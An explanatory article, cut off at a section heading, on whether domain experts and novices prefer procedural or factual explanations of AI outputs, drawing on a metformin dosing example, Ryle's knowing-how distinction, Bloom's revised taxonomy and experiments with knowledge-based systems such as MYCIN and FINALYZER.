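# Procedural and factual explanations of AI outputs for experts and novices

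## What procedural and factual explanations are

An explanation of an AI output is anything a system provides alongside its answer to help a person understand, check or act on that answer. Programmers have built such explanations since the era of knowledge-based systems (1970s to 2000s), which gave advice by applying rules taken from human experts. Explanations are now studied in their own research field, explainable AI (XAI), and chatbot users can ask for an explanation of an answer.

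A procedural explanation consists of steps, either the steps that led to the output or the steps a person should follow. A factual explanation consists of statements of fact, such as definitions, properties and causes, rather than steps. A recurring claim in writing on the subject is that people who know a field prefer steps, while newcomers prefer facts in conversational prose. Whether this is true matters to designers who serve both groups with one system, because they have to choose which kind of explanation it shows first.

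### One output, four texts

A patient with type 2 diabetes has taken metformin, a common blood-sugar tablet, for some years. In the latest blood test, the patient's estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR) is 38. This is an estimate of how much fluid the kidneys filter from the blood, in millilitres per minute, scaled to a standard body size. A decision aid, a program that advises clinicians as they prescribe, returns the line "Review the metformin dose." The table shows two explanations of that line, one giving facts and the other giving steps. Each is written in a conversational style (plain, connected prose addressed to the reader) and in a terse style.

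| | Conversational | Terse |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Metformin leaves the body largely through the kidneys. Your patient's eGFR of 38 is a moderate reduction, so the drug can build up in the blood. Metformin also makes the liver take up less lactate, which is why a build-up raises the risk of lactic acidosis, a rare and sometimes fatal excess of acid. Below 30, metformin is contraindicated. | eGFR 38: moderate renal impairment. Renal excretion; accumulation as eGFR falls. Lower hepatic lactate uptake. Lactic acidosis: rare, sometimes fatal, risk rises with accumulation. Contraindicated <30. |
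| Procedural | Start from the latest eGFR, which is 38. If it were below 30, you would stop metformin. Since it lies between 30 and 44, ask whether the benefit of staying on the drug still outweighs the risk for this patient. If it does, look at the daily dose and consider bringing it down to 1,000 mg at most. Then repeat the blood test at least once a year, and more often if the patient is elderly or likely to lose more kidney function. | 1. Latest eGFR: 38. 2. <30: stop. 3. 30–44: weigh benefit and risk of continuing. 4. If continuing: review dose, consider max. 1,000 mg/day. 5. Repeat eGFR at least yearly; more often if elderly or at risk. |

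Official documents agree on the facts here but differ on one of the steps. The US label, A-S Medication Solutions' *METFORMIN HYDROCHLORIDE tablets, for oral use* (2026), states that the kidneys excrete a substantial share of the drug, that the drug reduces the liver's uptake of lactate, and that the reported cases of lactic acidosis occurred mainly in patients with significant kidney impairment. The label lists an eGFR below 30 as a contraindication and advises against starting metformin when eGFR is between 30 and 45. If eGFR drops below 45 in a patient already on the drug, it directs the prescriber to assess benefit and risk. Its dosage section does not set a lower maximum dose for that patient than the general adult maximum of 2,550 mg a day.

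European practice goes further. The European Medicines Agency's *Metformin and metformin-containing medicines* (2016) recommends that prescribers consider reduced doses between 30 and 59. According to the French drug bulletin Prescrire, the agency's expert committee settled on daily maximums of 2,000 mg from 45 to 59 and 1,000 mg from 30 to 44. Primary Care Notebook, a reference site for clinicians in Britain, suggests a review of the dose and a possible maximum of 1,000 mg at 30–44. The product summary from the Nigerian regulator, NAFDAC (2024), has the same maximum and adds kidney tests every three to six months for patients such as the elderly and those at higher risk of further decline. Step 4 is therefore sound advice in Britain and Nigeria but goes beyond the label in the United States, while the factual texts hold in all three countries. Procedures usually come from a particular authority,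 and a reader who gets only the steps cannot tell which one.

### Knowing that and knowing how

The two kinds of explanation draw on two kinds of knowledge, which psychologists call procedural and declarative. Philosophers mostly use the terms in the title of Gilbert Ryle's 1945 lecture, *Knowing How and Knowing That*. Ryle complained that philosophers had neglected the familiar difference between "knowing that something is the case and knowing how to do things". According to Kremer's *Ryle's "Intellectualist Legend" in Historical Context*, he was attacking the doctrine that a practical activity counts as intelligent only because inner acts of considering propositions accompany it. On that doctrine, a physician who adjusts a dose well does so by first running through the relevant truths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* reports that Ryle thought the two were distinct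 kinds of knowledge, and that a person can display know-how without displaying any knowledge of truths.

Navarro (2021), in *Knowing how to*, traces the present dispute to 2001, when Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson defended a version of the view Ryle had attacked. As Pavese formulates that view in *Skill in Epistemology II*, knowing how to do something means knowing a true answer to the question of how one could do it oneself. On the plainest reading of this formula, someone who has understood and believed the five steps in the table already knows how to review a metformin dose. If Ryle was right, that reader has learned some truths about a method but may still be very bad at reviewing a dose.

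The psychological version of the distinction comes mainly from John Anderson's ACT theory (Adaptive Control of Thought), a model of how the mind stores and uses knowledge. *Metacognitive Skill Learning* (Conway-Smith, 2026) describes the resulting account of skill. In the first, declarative stage, a learner holds instructions as explicit statements and works through them slowly. In the associative stage, practice links situations to responses. In the automatic stage, the learner performs the routine quickly and with little conscious access to it. By then the learner has a set of production rules, which pair a condition with an action, such as "*if* the patient takes metformin and the eGFR is below 30, *then* stop the drug."

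According to the theory, written steps are declarative knowledge when they are read, just as facts are, and become procedural knowledge only through practice. The word "procedural" in "procedural explanation" therefore describes the text and does not specify what the reader gains from it. The theory also implies that the two kinds of text sometimes overlap. "Below 30, metformin is contraindicated" is phrased as a fact, but a practised prescriber uses it as an if-then production rule.

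Research on language models sometimes defines the two types more strictly. *Meta-Cognitive Analysis* (2024) used GPT-4 to split worked solutions into declarative knowledge, meaning mutually independent facts that are crucial to the question, and procedural knowledge, meaning a general strategy with every specific fact removed. By that standard, the procedural texts in the table are not purely procedural, because they contain specific facts. Without the figures 38, 30 and 1,000 mg, only advice to compare kidney function with the drug's limits and adjust would remain, and nobody could act on that. Explanations that people can use nearly always mix the two types, so it is sensible to classify a text by how it is organised. If its sentences follow the order of actions or inferences to carry out, the explanation is procedural.

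It also helps to separate the content of an explanation from its result. In *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2023) distinguish two results, comprehension (knowing that) and enabledness (knowing how). Either can be shallow or deep. One of their examples is a seven-line program that prints the song "99 bottles" with a loop that counts down. Someone with shallow comprehension knows that the program prints the song. Someone with deep comprehension also understands how the counter and the loop's condition affect each other, and may notice that the program will eventually print "1 bottles". Shallow enabledness is enough to make the song start at 77, but fixing the "1 bottles" line takes deep enabledness. Buschmeier and colleagues hold that the two results depend on each other, because complex actions regularly require some comprehension.

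The metformin case illustrates how facts can help a person act, and how someone who knows only the steps may have very little idea why an action is right. A nurse who has learned only the five steps can deal with an eGFR of 38. Suppose the patient then telephones after two days of severe vomiting. The European Medicines Agency advises such patients to stop metformin for a short time and speak with their doctor, since dehydration raises the risk of lactic acidosis. The five steps don't cover this, but a nurse who knows that the drug leaves through the kidneys and can build up has at least a reason to worry.

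### Bloom's revised taxonomy

Writers often use Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme from education, to explain why experts and novices differ. In 1949 Benjamin Bloom, an examiner at the University of Chicago, began convening specialists so that universities could share test questions that measured the same learning goal. Their taxonomy, published in 1956, had six categories of learning goal (knowledge, comprehension, application, analysis, synthesis and evaluation), and they assumed that a student had to master each one before the next. Lorin Anderson (not the Anderson who wrote ACT) and David Krathwohl led a revision published in 2001.

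The main change to Bloom's taxonomy was from a list to a grid. *A Revision of Bloom's Taxonomy* (Krathwohl, 2002) points out that a learning goal has a noun and a verb. In "remember the law of supply and demand", the law is the noun and "remember" is the verb. The revised taxonomy puts nouns and verbs on separate dimensions and groups the nouns into four kinds of knowledge.

| Kind of knowledge | What it covers | In the metformin case |
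|---|---|---|
| Factual | Terms and specific details, the basic elements of a field | The patient's eGFR is 38 |
| Conceptual | How the elements relate: categories, principles, theories and models | Weaker kidneys clear less metformin, so it builds up |
| Procedural | How to do something, with criteria for when to use which method | Compare the eGFR with 30 and 45, then stop, review or continue |
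| Metacognitive | Knowledge about thinking, one's own included | I tend to overlook an eGFR that falls slowly |

The verbs fall under six cognitive processes. Remembering means retrieving knowledge from long-term memory, understanding means working out the meaning of what one has been taught, and applying means carrying out a procedure. Analysing means breaking material into parts and finding how they relate, evaluating means judging by criteria, and creating means putting elements together into something new. Krathwohl demonstrates the grid with a history unit about colonial America. Remembering the specific parts of the British Parliamentary Acts goes in the cell for factual knowledge and remembering. Explaining the Acts' consequences for different groups of colonists goes in the cell for conceptual knowledge and understanding.

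Classified by the same method, the metformin texts fall into several cells. The factual texts contain a few plain details, such as the value 38, but most of their sentences relate kidneys, drug and lactate to one another, and a reader who understands them can explain the advice. They therefore belong mainly under understanding conceptual knowledge, and "factual explanation", as used here, covers two of the taxonomy's rows, factual and conceptual knowledge. The procedural texts belong mainly under applying procedural knowledge, where the cut-offs of 30 and 45 count as criteria for choosing a procedure. One of their five steps, weighing benefit against risk, belongs under evaluating and conceptual knowledge instead, because Krathwohl classifies the criteria behind an evaluation as conceptual knowledge in the history unit. The conversational and terse versions fall into the same cells because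 the grid has no axis for style.

The taxonomy was designed for learning goals, so applying it to texts is an extension, though one with precedents. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a very large collection of web pages for training language models, labels each page by kind of knowledge and cognitive process. A language model assigned these labels without being given definitions. *A Learning Approach for Increasing AI Literacy Via XAI in Informal Settings* (Sneirson, Chai and Howley, 2024) describes a more careful application, which surveyed 33 designers of interactive web pages that teach the public how AI techniques work and sorted their goals into the taxonomy's grid. The verbs were easy to classify, but the kinds of knowledge required a coding manual. Two coders then reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.71, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. That is respectable, but two careful people will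 still sometimes put the same goal in different rows.

Of the 25 learning goals that the designers wrote for their audience in their own words, nine were metacognitive, seven procedural, seven conceptual and only two factual. When they chose from goals that Sneirson and colleagues had inferred from the pages, they picked conceptual ones most often. These goals don't show what readers would choose, but they do suggest that people who explain AI for a living see nothing odd in offering procedural knowledge to newcomers.

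Krathwohl's account of the taxonomy gives weaker support than a popular reading does to the idea that novices want factual explanations and experts want procedural ones. *Web-CogReasoner* (2025), a project that trains AI agents to use websites, matches factual, conceptual and procedural knowledge to three stages (perceiving, understanding and executing) and presents the sequence as the natural course of human learning. On that reading, novices are at the factual stage and experts at the procedural one, and each would ask for the matching kind of explanation. Krathwohl mentions more complex kinds of knowledge in passing, but the hierarchy he describes and defends orders the six cognitive processes, and the taxonomy lets even those categories overlap. In his example of an overlap, explaining, which belongs to understanding, is more complex than executing, which belongs to applying. By the taxonomy's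 account, then, a reader who must be able to explain the metformin advice may have a harder task than one who must follow it. Whether actual learners follow the three-stage sequence is a separate question, as is the rival explanation from cognitive load theory, which starts from the limits of working memory.

### Three things that go by the name "procedural"

A physician who asks the decision aid for "the steps" could mean three things. She may want a reasoning trace, which describes how the system got from its input to its output, for example, that it found 38 in the laboratory record, matched it to the band from 30 to 44 and returned the advice for that band. She may want the accepted method of her field, which is how a competent prescriber would arrive at the advice, regardless of how the system did. Or she may want instructions for what to do now, such as opening the prescription, lowering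 the dose and booking a blood test. The procedural texts in the table blend accepted method with instructions and contain no reasoning trace.

In a knowledge-based system, the trace and the accepted method could nearly coincide, since the program applied rules that experts had supplied. With a language model, they can differ. Two prompts in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) illustrate this. One instructs the model to think step by step and put its answer at the end. The other asks for the answer first and then an explanation in a fixed number of steps, one sentence each. Both produce something that looks like worked reasoning, but with the second prompt the model gives its answer before it writes any steps. Even steps that come before the answer may misdescribe what produced it, which is the problem of faithfulness.

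Instructions can concern the patient or the software. *How to Support Users in Understanding Intelligent Systems?* (2020) distinguishes what users learn about a system and its outputs from interaction knowledge, or knowing how to work with the system. "Lower the dose" is a medical instruction. "Enter a reason if you override this alert" is also procedural, but it concerns the software, and a physician with thirty years' experience may need it more than a student who has used the program all week.

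Good explanations of a method also tend to include facts. *Improving Procedural Skill Explanations via Constrained Generation* (2025) judged explanations of skills on purpose (what a step is for), cause (why it works) and decomposition (how the whole breaks into parts). It then checked whether non-experts could recognise each structure where experts had expected it. Agreement between the two groups was measured by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms. The best system, which built its answers on a structured model of the skill, scored 0.84 for purpose, 0.77 for cause and 0.75 for decomposition. An ordinary GPT model scored about 0.57 on both cause and decomposition. Purpose and cause are both reasons, so a bare list of steps, such as the terse procedural text in the table, would score badly as an explanation of a procedure.

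Claims about who prefers procedural explanations depend on what "procedural" means, because its different senses could suit different people. A physician who suspects that a decision aid has made an error can use a trace of the steps it took, while a newly qualified nurse may mostly want instructions. Experts and novices could therefore both prefer "procedural explanations" but mean different texts.

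### Expertise in the field and expertise in AI

"Expert" is also ambiguous. A domain expert is skilled in the field the output is about, here a physician or a pharmacist, and may know little about AI. A novice is new to that field, whatever they know about AI, so a machine-learning engineer who has just learned that he has diabetes is a novice when reading the metformin advice.

Much writing on explainable AI conflates expertise in AI with expertise in the domain where it is used. It contrasts novices who want something simple and intuitive with experts who want algorithms, performance figures and chains of reasoning, but those experts sound more like engineers than physicians. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) treats background in AI as a characteristic in its own right. It gives the example of a self-driving car, whose riders mostly lack the engineers' AI background and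 so have different needs and goals when they seek an explanation. The study compared how people with and without an AI background perceived several types of explanation, and it describes how that background can influence their interpretations. This is good evidence that AI expertise matters, but it cannot establish what domain experts want. Similarly, a study that recruits computer scientists as its "experts" and asks them about medical advice does not measure what medical experts want.

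### The claim under examination

The claim is that, when shown the same AI output, domain experts choose a procedural explanation more often than novices do, and novices more often choose a factual explanation in a conversational style. Because the claim compares groups, a few physicians who prefer factual explanations would not refute it. It concerns which explanations people choose, and these may differ from the ones that help them decide well. It does not specify which sense of "procedural" is meant.

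The hypothesis's largest weakness is that it changes content and style together. "Facts in conversational prose" specifies both, and the expert's alternative is, in practice, often a terse list. But the two can vary separately. The US drug regulator's safety notice on metformin, FDA (2016), has one passage for patients and another for clinicians. Patients read that they should not take the drug if they have severe kidney problems, and clinicians read that it is contraindicated below an eGFR of 30, which is the same rule in different words. The patients' passage also contains steps, such as telling a health professional about kidney trouble before taking the medicine. Language models make this sort of rewording easy. *ELI-Why* (2025) cites work in which they adjust an explanation's complexity, formality and use of specialised language.

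A little arithmetic shows how the mixture can mislead. Let $u$ stand for how much a novice likes a text, with $F$ or $P$ for factual or procedural content and $C$ or $T$ for conversational or terse style. Then

$$u(F,C) - u(P,T) = [u(F,C) - u(P,C)] + [u(P,C) - u(P,T)].$$

The first bracket is the effect of content with the style held conversational, and the second is the effect of style with the content held procedural. Suppose a novice rates the conversational facts 6 out of 10, the conversational steps 7 and the terse steps 3. If offered only the conversational facts and the terse steps, the novice picks the facts by a margin of 3, and an experimenter might report a preference for factual content. But the content effect is 6 − 7 = −1, so the novice prefers steps to facts when both are conversational.

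Older experiments had the same problem. The literature review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) lists one in which participants received an expert system's advice with no explanation, with a prose explanation or with the system's rules. The prose and the rules differed in style, and quite possibly in content too, depending on what the prose contained. To separate style from content, an experimenter has to offer conversational steps or terse facts alongside the usual terse steps and conversational facts. The test has to include domain experts as well as novices, since a physician who picks the numbered list may simply be short of time.

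## What experts and novices chose in knowledge-based systems

The most direct tests of the claim come from experiments in the 1990s and 2000s in which accountants, auditors, loan officers and computer technicians used knowledge-based systems. Many of these programs separated steps from facts. Users had to request a particular type of explanation, so researchers could count what each group requested instead of relying on what people said they liked. The programs also stored their rules explicitly, so they could display the ones they had used.

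### A program that could show its own steps

The model for these systems was MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised physicians on infections and antibiotics. It held its medical knowledge as if-then rules. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues reproduce a rule that if an organism has a negative gram stain and a round shape, it is probably *Neisseria*, with a certainty of 0.8, where 1 is definite. MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying the organism. It tried the rules that could settle the goal, and checked each rule's conditions by running further rules or asking the physician. As it worked, it stored a history tree in which each node held a goal, the rules tried for it, and whether each rule had succeeded or which condition had stopped it.

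Two commands let the physician read this tree. Suppose the program has just asked whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. If the physician types WHY, the screen shows the rule being applied. In this case, the rule is that because the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to live with or without oxygen), it very probably belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria, if the infection began outside hospital. A second WHY moves up to the larger goal of identifying the organism. HOW moves down to the grounds for a statement. For the gram stain, the screen shows "You said so" and the number of the question the physician answered.

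This was a true reasoning trace, since the rules on the screen had produced the answer, but it could still be a poor explanation. Southwick (1991), in *Explaining reasoning*, objects that every user got the same trace, and that it included rules programmers had added for book-keeping or speed. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, points out that MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, and the numbers reflected only the order in which people had entered them. If a physician wondered why the program considered alcoholism before steroids, the only reason might have been that rule 535 came before rule 543.

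### Reasons, strategies and definitions

Clancey found a larger gap when he tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. One rule is not to prescribe tetracycline, an antibiotic, to a child under eight. It omits the reason, which is that the drug settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. A student can therefore read an accurate trace of this rule and learn what to do without learning the reason for it.

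Clancey reports that even practising physicians, when asked to justify rules they believed and followed, very often could not, or came up with reasons slowly and tentatively. The ACT account of skill would predict this for well-practised rules. An expert may well lack the reason for a familiar step, so an explanation that supplies only the step gives that expert nothing new.

Designers responded by adding knowledge to their systems, which came to offer four main types of explanatory text. Southwick illustrates three of them with a program that diagnoses a car whose engine has died. A trace states that the engine spluttered and that the program links spluttering to the fuel filter. A strategy explanation states that the program checked the fuel system first because the symptoms suggested a fuel problem. A justification, which Southwick calls a deep explanation, states that a clogged filter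 keeps petrol from reaching the carburettor. Other systems added definitions of technical terms. For the metformin advice, the four types might read as follows.

| Type | Example | Kind of explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | The record shows an eGFR of 38. That lies in the band from 30 to 44, and the rule for that band returns "Review the metformin dose." | Procedural |
| Strategy | The program looks for reasons to stop the drug before it considers the dose. | Procedural |
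| Justification | Weaker kidneys clear less metformin, so the drug can build up in the blood. | Factual |
| Definition | The eGFR is an estimate of how much fluid the kidneys filter. | Factual |

Southwick uses "procedural explanation" for any account of a system's reasoning, including deep explanations, even though deep explanations consist of facts.

Shortliffe, who helped build MYCIN, and Wallis thought that rules often left out causes that experts knew and novices needed. The prototype in their paper, *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, gave all users causal facts rather than procedures, and matched the complexity to their expertise. Users rated their own expertise from 1 to 10, and the program normally mentioned only concepts whose complexity lay between that number and two points above it. A user at level 3 who asked how an overactive parathyroid gland causes kidney stones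 was told that the gland raises calcium in the blood, which leads to stones. A user at level 7 who asked how the same disorder breaks down bone got a biochemical explanation that included the cells that do the damage.

### Before the advice and after it

Explanations also differ in when a user can read them. A feedforward explanation comes before the advice, while the user is still entering data, and describes in general terms why an item matters. A feedback explanation comes after the advice and explains how or why the program reached it. In the metformin case, a note beside the eGFR field about kidneys and drug clearance is feedforward, while an explanation of the advice "Review the metformin dose" is feedback.

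*An experimental investigation of the use of explanations provided by knowledge-based systems* (Dhaliwal, 1993) reports a laboratory experiment in which 80 novices and experts used a financial analysis system that offered Why, How and Strategic explanations. People used feedback explanations significantly more than feedforward ones, and Strategic explanations least of the three types. Expertise affected which types of explanation people used but not what proportion of the available explanations they used, which contradicts the idea that experts can do without explanations.

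Users also opened the most explanations when they partly agreed with the program, and the fewest when they agreed with it almost completely or hardly at all. A physician who is sure that a decision aid is right or wrong has little reason to read its explanations. Experts and novices may well differ in how often they are sure, so differences in what they open could partly reflect how much they agree with the program rather than which kind of explanation they prefer.

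Dhaliwal also compared how much people used the explanations with their results. The more feedback explanations people used, the more accurate their judgments became, but they did not find the explanations any more useful. Greater use of feedforward explanations went with higher ratings of usefulness but had no effect on accuracy. A designer who kept only the explanations that users rated as useful would therefore have dropped the ones that improved accuracy.

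### Choices that fit the claim

The best support for the claim comes from insolvency work, in which accountants judge what should happen to a company that cannot pay its debts. In *The Differential Use And Effect Of Knowledge-Based System Explanations*, Arnold, Clark and colleagues (2006) recruited 146 insolvency professionals to complete a complex judgment task using a fully functioning system. The 64 partners and managers counted as experts, and the 82 people in lower grades (senior and staff) counted as novices. The system supplied feedback explanations, feedforward explanations and definitions.

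Novices used more explanations that conveyed declarative knowledge, and experts used more that conveyed procedural knowledge. As far as content goes, this matches the claim. The result deserves more weight than most because the sample was large for this literature, the participants were working professionals and the system was real.

Two other differences complicate this result. Novices also made more use of a type that Arnold and colleagues call "initial problem solving", which, judging by the name, helps users get started on a problem rather than giving them plain facts. The groups differed in timing too, with novices opening more feedforward explanations and experts opening more feedback explanations. Timing and content tend to go together, because a system can show the steps behind a recommendation only once it has made one, so earlier explanations lean towards general facts. A partner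 who goes straight to the recommendation will therefore open fewer facts and more steps, even if she has no preference between them.

*An experimental study of the use and effects of hypertext-based explanations* (Mao, 1995) shows how much the placement of explanations can matter. Twenty-six experienced professionals and 29 accounting students worked on a realistic financial analysis problem, each using one of two systems that contained the same information. One presented explanations as ordinary linear text. The other used hypertext, which let users reach deep explanations through links. The computer logged every request, and participants thought aloud as they worked.

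Both experts and novices requested significantly more deep explanations with hypertext than with linear text, and decisions became more accurate. People in the hypertext group requested about 37% of their deep explanations while making a judgment rather than while reading about a concept in the abstract. "How" explanations made up about 28% of deep explanation requests with linear text and 42% with hypertext. Both formats contained the same information, but hypertext made it easier to reach. *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation* concludes that even a single keystroke can affect whether a person decides to view an explanation.

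In Mao's comparison of the two groups, How explanations made up a much higher percentage of the experts' requests than of the novices', and Why and Strategic explanations a lower one. This may not be a second confirmation of the claim, because How covered two different things in a closely related system, FINALYZER. *Knowledge-based Support in a Group Decision Making Context* (Nah and Benbasat, 2004) reports that asking How about a recommendation produced a trace of how the system had reached it, while asking How about a concept, such as a financial ratio, produced a fact, the concept's definition. Since Mao counts How requests among the deep explanations as well, some of the experts' How requests were probably requests for definitions. The experts may have wanted to see how the system computed a ratio before they trusted its verdict.

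Experts can devote a larger share of their requests to How explanations than novices do and still open fewer of them. Suppose a novice opens 20 explanations, 8 of them How, and an expert opens 8, 5 of them How. How explanations make up 40% of the novice's requests and about 63% of the expert's, but the novice has opened more of them. Mao's result describes how people divided their requests, so a designer deciding what to put on the screen would also need the counts.

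The think-aloud recordings, in some ways more informative than the totals, showed that experts and novices used explanations for different purposes. They also showed that people could struggle to understand a recommendation when they lacked the relevant knowledge and could not easily reach a deep explanation. Deep explanations helped most when the recommendation involved an unfamiliar concept. The demand for facts therefore depends on a gap in a person's knowledge at a particular moment, and experts have such gaps too, though fewer.

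### When the task matters as much as the person

Lamberti and Wallace (1990), in *Intelligent Interface Design*, measured how well people worked, not which explanations they chose. In their field study, more and less skilled employees solved diagnostic problems with an expert system. Besides skill, the study examined the format of the knowledge (procedural or declarative), the uncertainty of the task, and whether a question called for concrete or abstract knowledge. *Intelligent-systems design*, a Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute thesis with the same factors, describes the setting as a multinational computer manufacturer and the task as diagnosing computers. In computer repair, a concrete question might be which part to replace, and an abstract one might be what sort of fault could produce a given pattern of errors.

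Skilled employees were faster, more accurate and more confident overall, but the system improved the performance of less skilled employees more. The less skilled were faster on concrete questions, while the skilled did better on abstract ones. Lamberti and Wallace also found a relationship between skill and task uncertainty, which they took to mean that users at different skill levels need formats that match how they picture the problem.

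Their conclusion agrees with the claim that format should depend on expertise, but it does not support a fixed rule of steps for experts and facts for novices. If the right format is the one that matches a person's picture of the problem, an expert might do best with steps on a routine fault and facts on a puzzling one. The result on concrete and abstract questions also cannot be treated as a result on facts and steps, because both facts and steps can be concrete or abstract. For example, "replace the memory board" is a concrete step, and "divide the system in half and test each half" is an abstract one. Novices who do well on concrete questions may be as happy with concrete steps as with concrete facts.

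The thesis also reports a negative correlation between users' confidence and their performance, although the skilled group was more confident and performed better. Perhaps the most confident people within each group did worst, in which case a user's confidence in an explanation would be a poor sign that it had helped. Alternatively, the analysis may have measured performance as time taken, so a lower number meant a better result.

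How much people use explanations also depends on what the system leaves them to do. *Explanations from knowledge-based systems and cooperative problem solving* describes a field experiment with 41 users of a working personal financial planning program. People used explanations more when the task required them to solve the problem together with the program. By the same logic, a physician who must weigh benefit against risk herself has more reason to open an explanation than one who only has to confirm a dose, and the two might well open different ones.

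### Evidence in favour of facts

Some results count against the claim that experts want steps above all. In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) asked 20 practising auditors to evaluate the conclusions of a simulated expert system for audit work, which provided traces, justifications and strategy explanations. Explanations made the system's advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justifications changed their attitudes the most. Auditors are domain experts, so traces should have done better if the claim were true.

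The claim could still hold, because Ye and Johnson measured persuasion rather than choice and tested no novices. The auditors might have opened the trace first if they could open only one text, and novices might have leaned even further towards justifications. Still, a designer who relied on the claim and gave auditors only a trace would have withheld the type of explanation that convinced them most. *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation* likewise found that the presence of justifications affected most of users' opinions of a system. Users even rated its ease of use differently, although the justifications did not change how easy it was to use.

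Experts also dispute facts, which they can do only if they see them. Nah and Benbasat asked six groups of professionals, who had on average 13 years of experience, and nine groups of business students to assess a fictional company's loan application. Each group had three people and used a system called FINALYZER to help them rate six aspects of the company's finances from 1 to 10. The system concluded that the company was accepting a lower asset turnover (fewer sales for each dollar of assets) in exchange for a higher profit margin. One professional called this "a dangerous conclusion". The turnover was certainly low, the professional said, but the margin might be high for some other reason, such as a better computer, and the low turnover might just be bad management. A list of the calculations behind the two ratios would not have answered this objection, because it was about cause and effect.

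The system influenced the professionals less overall. Nah and Benbasat totaled the differences between each group's six ratings and those of the senior analysts whose knowledge had gone into FINALYZER. The average total was 6.8 points for the professionals and 4.9 for the students, although both had started about equally far away. The students also rated the system as more useful, at 5.5 against 4.7. Nah and Benbasat attribute the gap partly to pride, arguing that experts use their knowledge to defend opinions they already hold. The expert who remarked on turnover had a good argument, which suggests a kinder explanation in at least that case. With only six groups of professionals, the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

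Arnold and colleagues, by contrast, found that experts adhered more closely to a system's recommendation when they used feedback explanations, and that the effect grew with the number they used. The two findings are compatible because Nah and Benbasat compared professionals with students, whereas Arnold and colleagues related experts' adherence to how many explanations they used. But these experts chose how much to read, and some may already have been inclined to accept the advice and read on to confirm it. Closer adherence is also useful only when the advice is right.

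In a different experiment, Smedley and colleagues tested what novices learn from each kind of explanation. They started from ACT-R, a later version of John Anderson's theory. They built eight versions of a knowledge-based system, with explanation prompts intended to convey declarative knowledge, procedural knowledge or both, and tried them on 294 students of accounting information systems. The results for their three predictions were as follows.

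| Prediction | Support |
|---|---|
| Declarative explanations improve declarative knowledge | Some |
| Declarative explanations improve procedural knowledge | Strong |
| Procedural explanations improve procedural knowledge | Lacking |

Facts improved the students' problem-solving skill, while steps had no clear effect on it, even though steps would be expected to teach that skill. The missing effect is weaker evidence than the positive one, because the procedural prompts may have been badly written. Still, the experiment gives designers a reason, independent of novices' preferences, to offer them facts. It is also evidence against giving beginners only a checklist when the aim is for them to manage later without one. The study had no expert group, so it doesn't show whether facts would help people who already have the skill as much.

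### Systems without rules

Systems that learn from data have no expert-written rules to display, so the trace is the type of explanation that transfers worst to them. A language model can write something that resembles MYCIN's reply to HOW, but unlike MYCIN it has no history tree to take the reply from. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* argues that decision makers can understand simple statistical models and defend them to the executives who must approve a decision, but can no longer do so with deep networks.

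The findings about people may transfer better than this suggests, because several of the experiments did not use a genuine trace either. FINALYZER was a simulation, which Nah and Benbasat adapted from the one in Dhaliwal's experiment. To build it, researchers recorded six senior financial analysts reasoning aloud about the loan case and based the system's analyses on what they said. Two accounting professors, three doctoral students and two junior analysts tried the program, and none noticed that it was not fully functional. Ye and Johnson's audit system was also a simulation. The participants were responding to texts that they took to be a program's reasoning, much as a chatbot user does today when reading a list of steps. Arnold and colleagues found their split between experts and novices with a working system, so the pattern does not depend on using a simulation.

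Language models have changed which explanations are easy to produce, however. MYCIN could generate a trace from its rules with little extra work, but somebody had to write the justifications by hand. A language model produces definitions, justifications and steps with equal ease, but traces that anyone can verify are now scarce. Users can also ask in their own words instead of choosing between How and Why on a menu. Mao's users changed their requests when the links changed, so the percentages from these studies are unlikely to predict well what people will ask a chatbot. The finding that people with different levels of experience ask for different things, and at different points in the task, is more likely to hold.

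These experiments leave two parts of the claim untested. None of them set out to measure the effect of conversational style, so they bear only on the choice between facts and steps. Their novices, such as junior insolvency staff and accounting students, also had a good deal of training. Nah and Benbasat describe theirs as "educated novices", comparable to entry-level financial analysts, and explicitly distinguish them from laypeople. None of the samples included anyone like a newly diagnosed diabetes patient who wants to know why his metformin dose needs a review.

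## What experts and novices ask of present AI systems

Researchers studying present AI systems usually show people ready-made explanations and ask people to rate, rank or discuss them. The results are stated preferences, which may not match the explanations people would open during their own work.

A direct test of the claim would sort explanations by Bloom's kinds of knowledge, offer the same ones to domain experts and novices, and count which ones each group chose. Such a study is hard to find. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) lists several projects that apply the taxonomy to language models. The closest is a 2025 framework by Zoumpoulidi and colleagues, which is designed to generate explanations aligned with the taxonomy, not to find out who prefers them. The claim about present systems therefore rests on indirect evidence from studies that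 compared other kinds of text or other groups of people.

*A general framework for scientifically inspired explanations in AI* (2020) cites a survey by Johnson and Johnson which suggests that experts teaching a task to a novice give facts before they explain how to do it. The framework's dialogue follows the same order. But this is indirect evidence about what novices ask for, because it describes what experts supply, and the novice ends up with both facts and steps.

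### The explanations on offer

Five types of explanation come up repeatedly in recent studies. The table applies them to the metformin advice, with invented figures.

| Type | Example | Kind of explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | The eGFR of 38 raised the score for "review the dose" most. Age raised it a little. | Factual, about the system |
| Counterfactual | With an eGFR of 65, the program would not have advised a review. | Factual, though a reader may take it as a hint about what to change |
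| Rule | If a patient takes metformin and the eGFR is below 45, the program advises a review 97% of the time. | Factual, but usable as a step |
| Account of the algorithm | The program reads the record, compares it with past cases and then calculates a score. | Procedural |
| Text about the field | Weaker kidneys clear less metformin. | Factual, about medicine |

Most of these are facts, and several are about the program rather than about kidneys or drugs. Feature attributions and counterfactuals are both factual explanations, so a preference for one over the other is little evidence of whether someone prefers factual or procedural explanations.

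### Mycologists and students with a mushroom classifier

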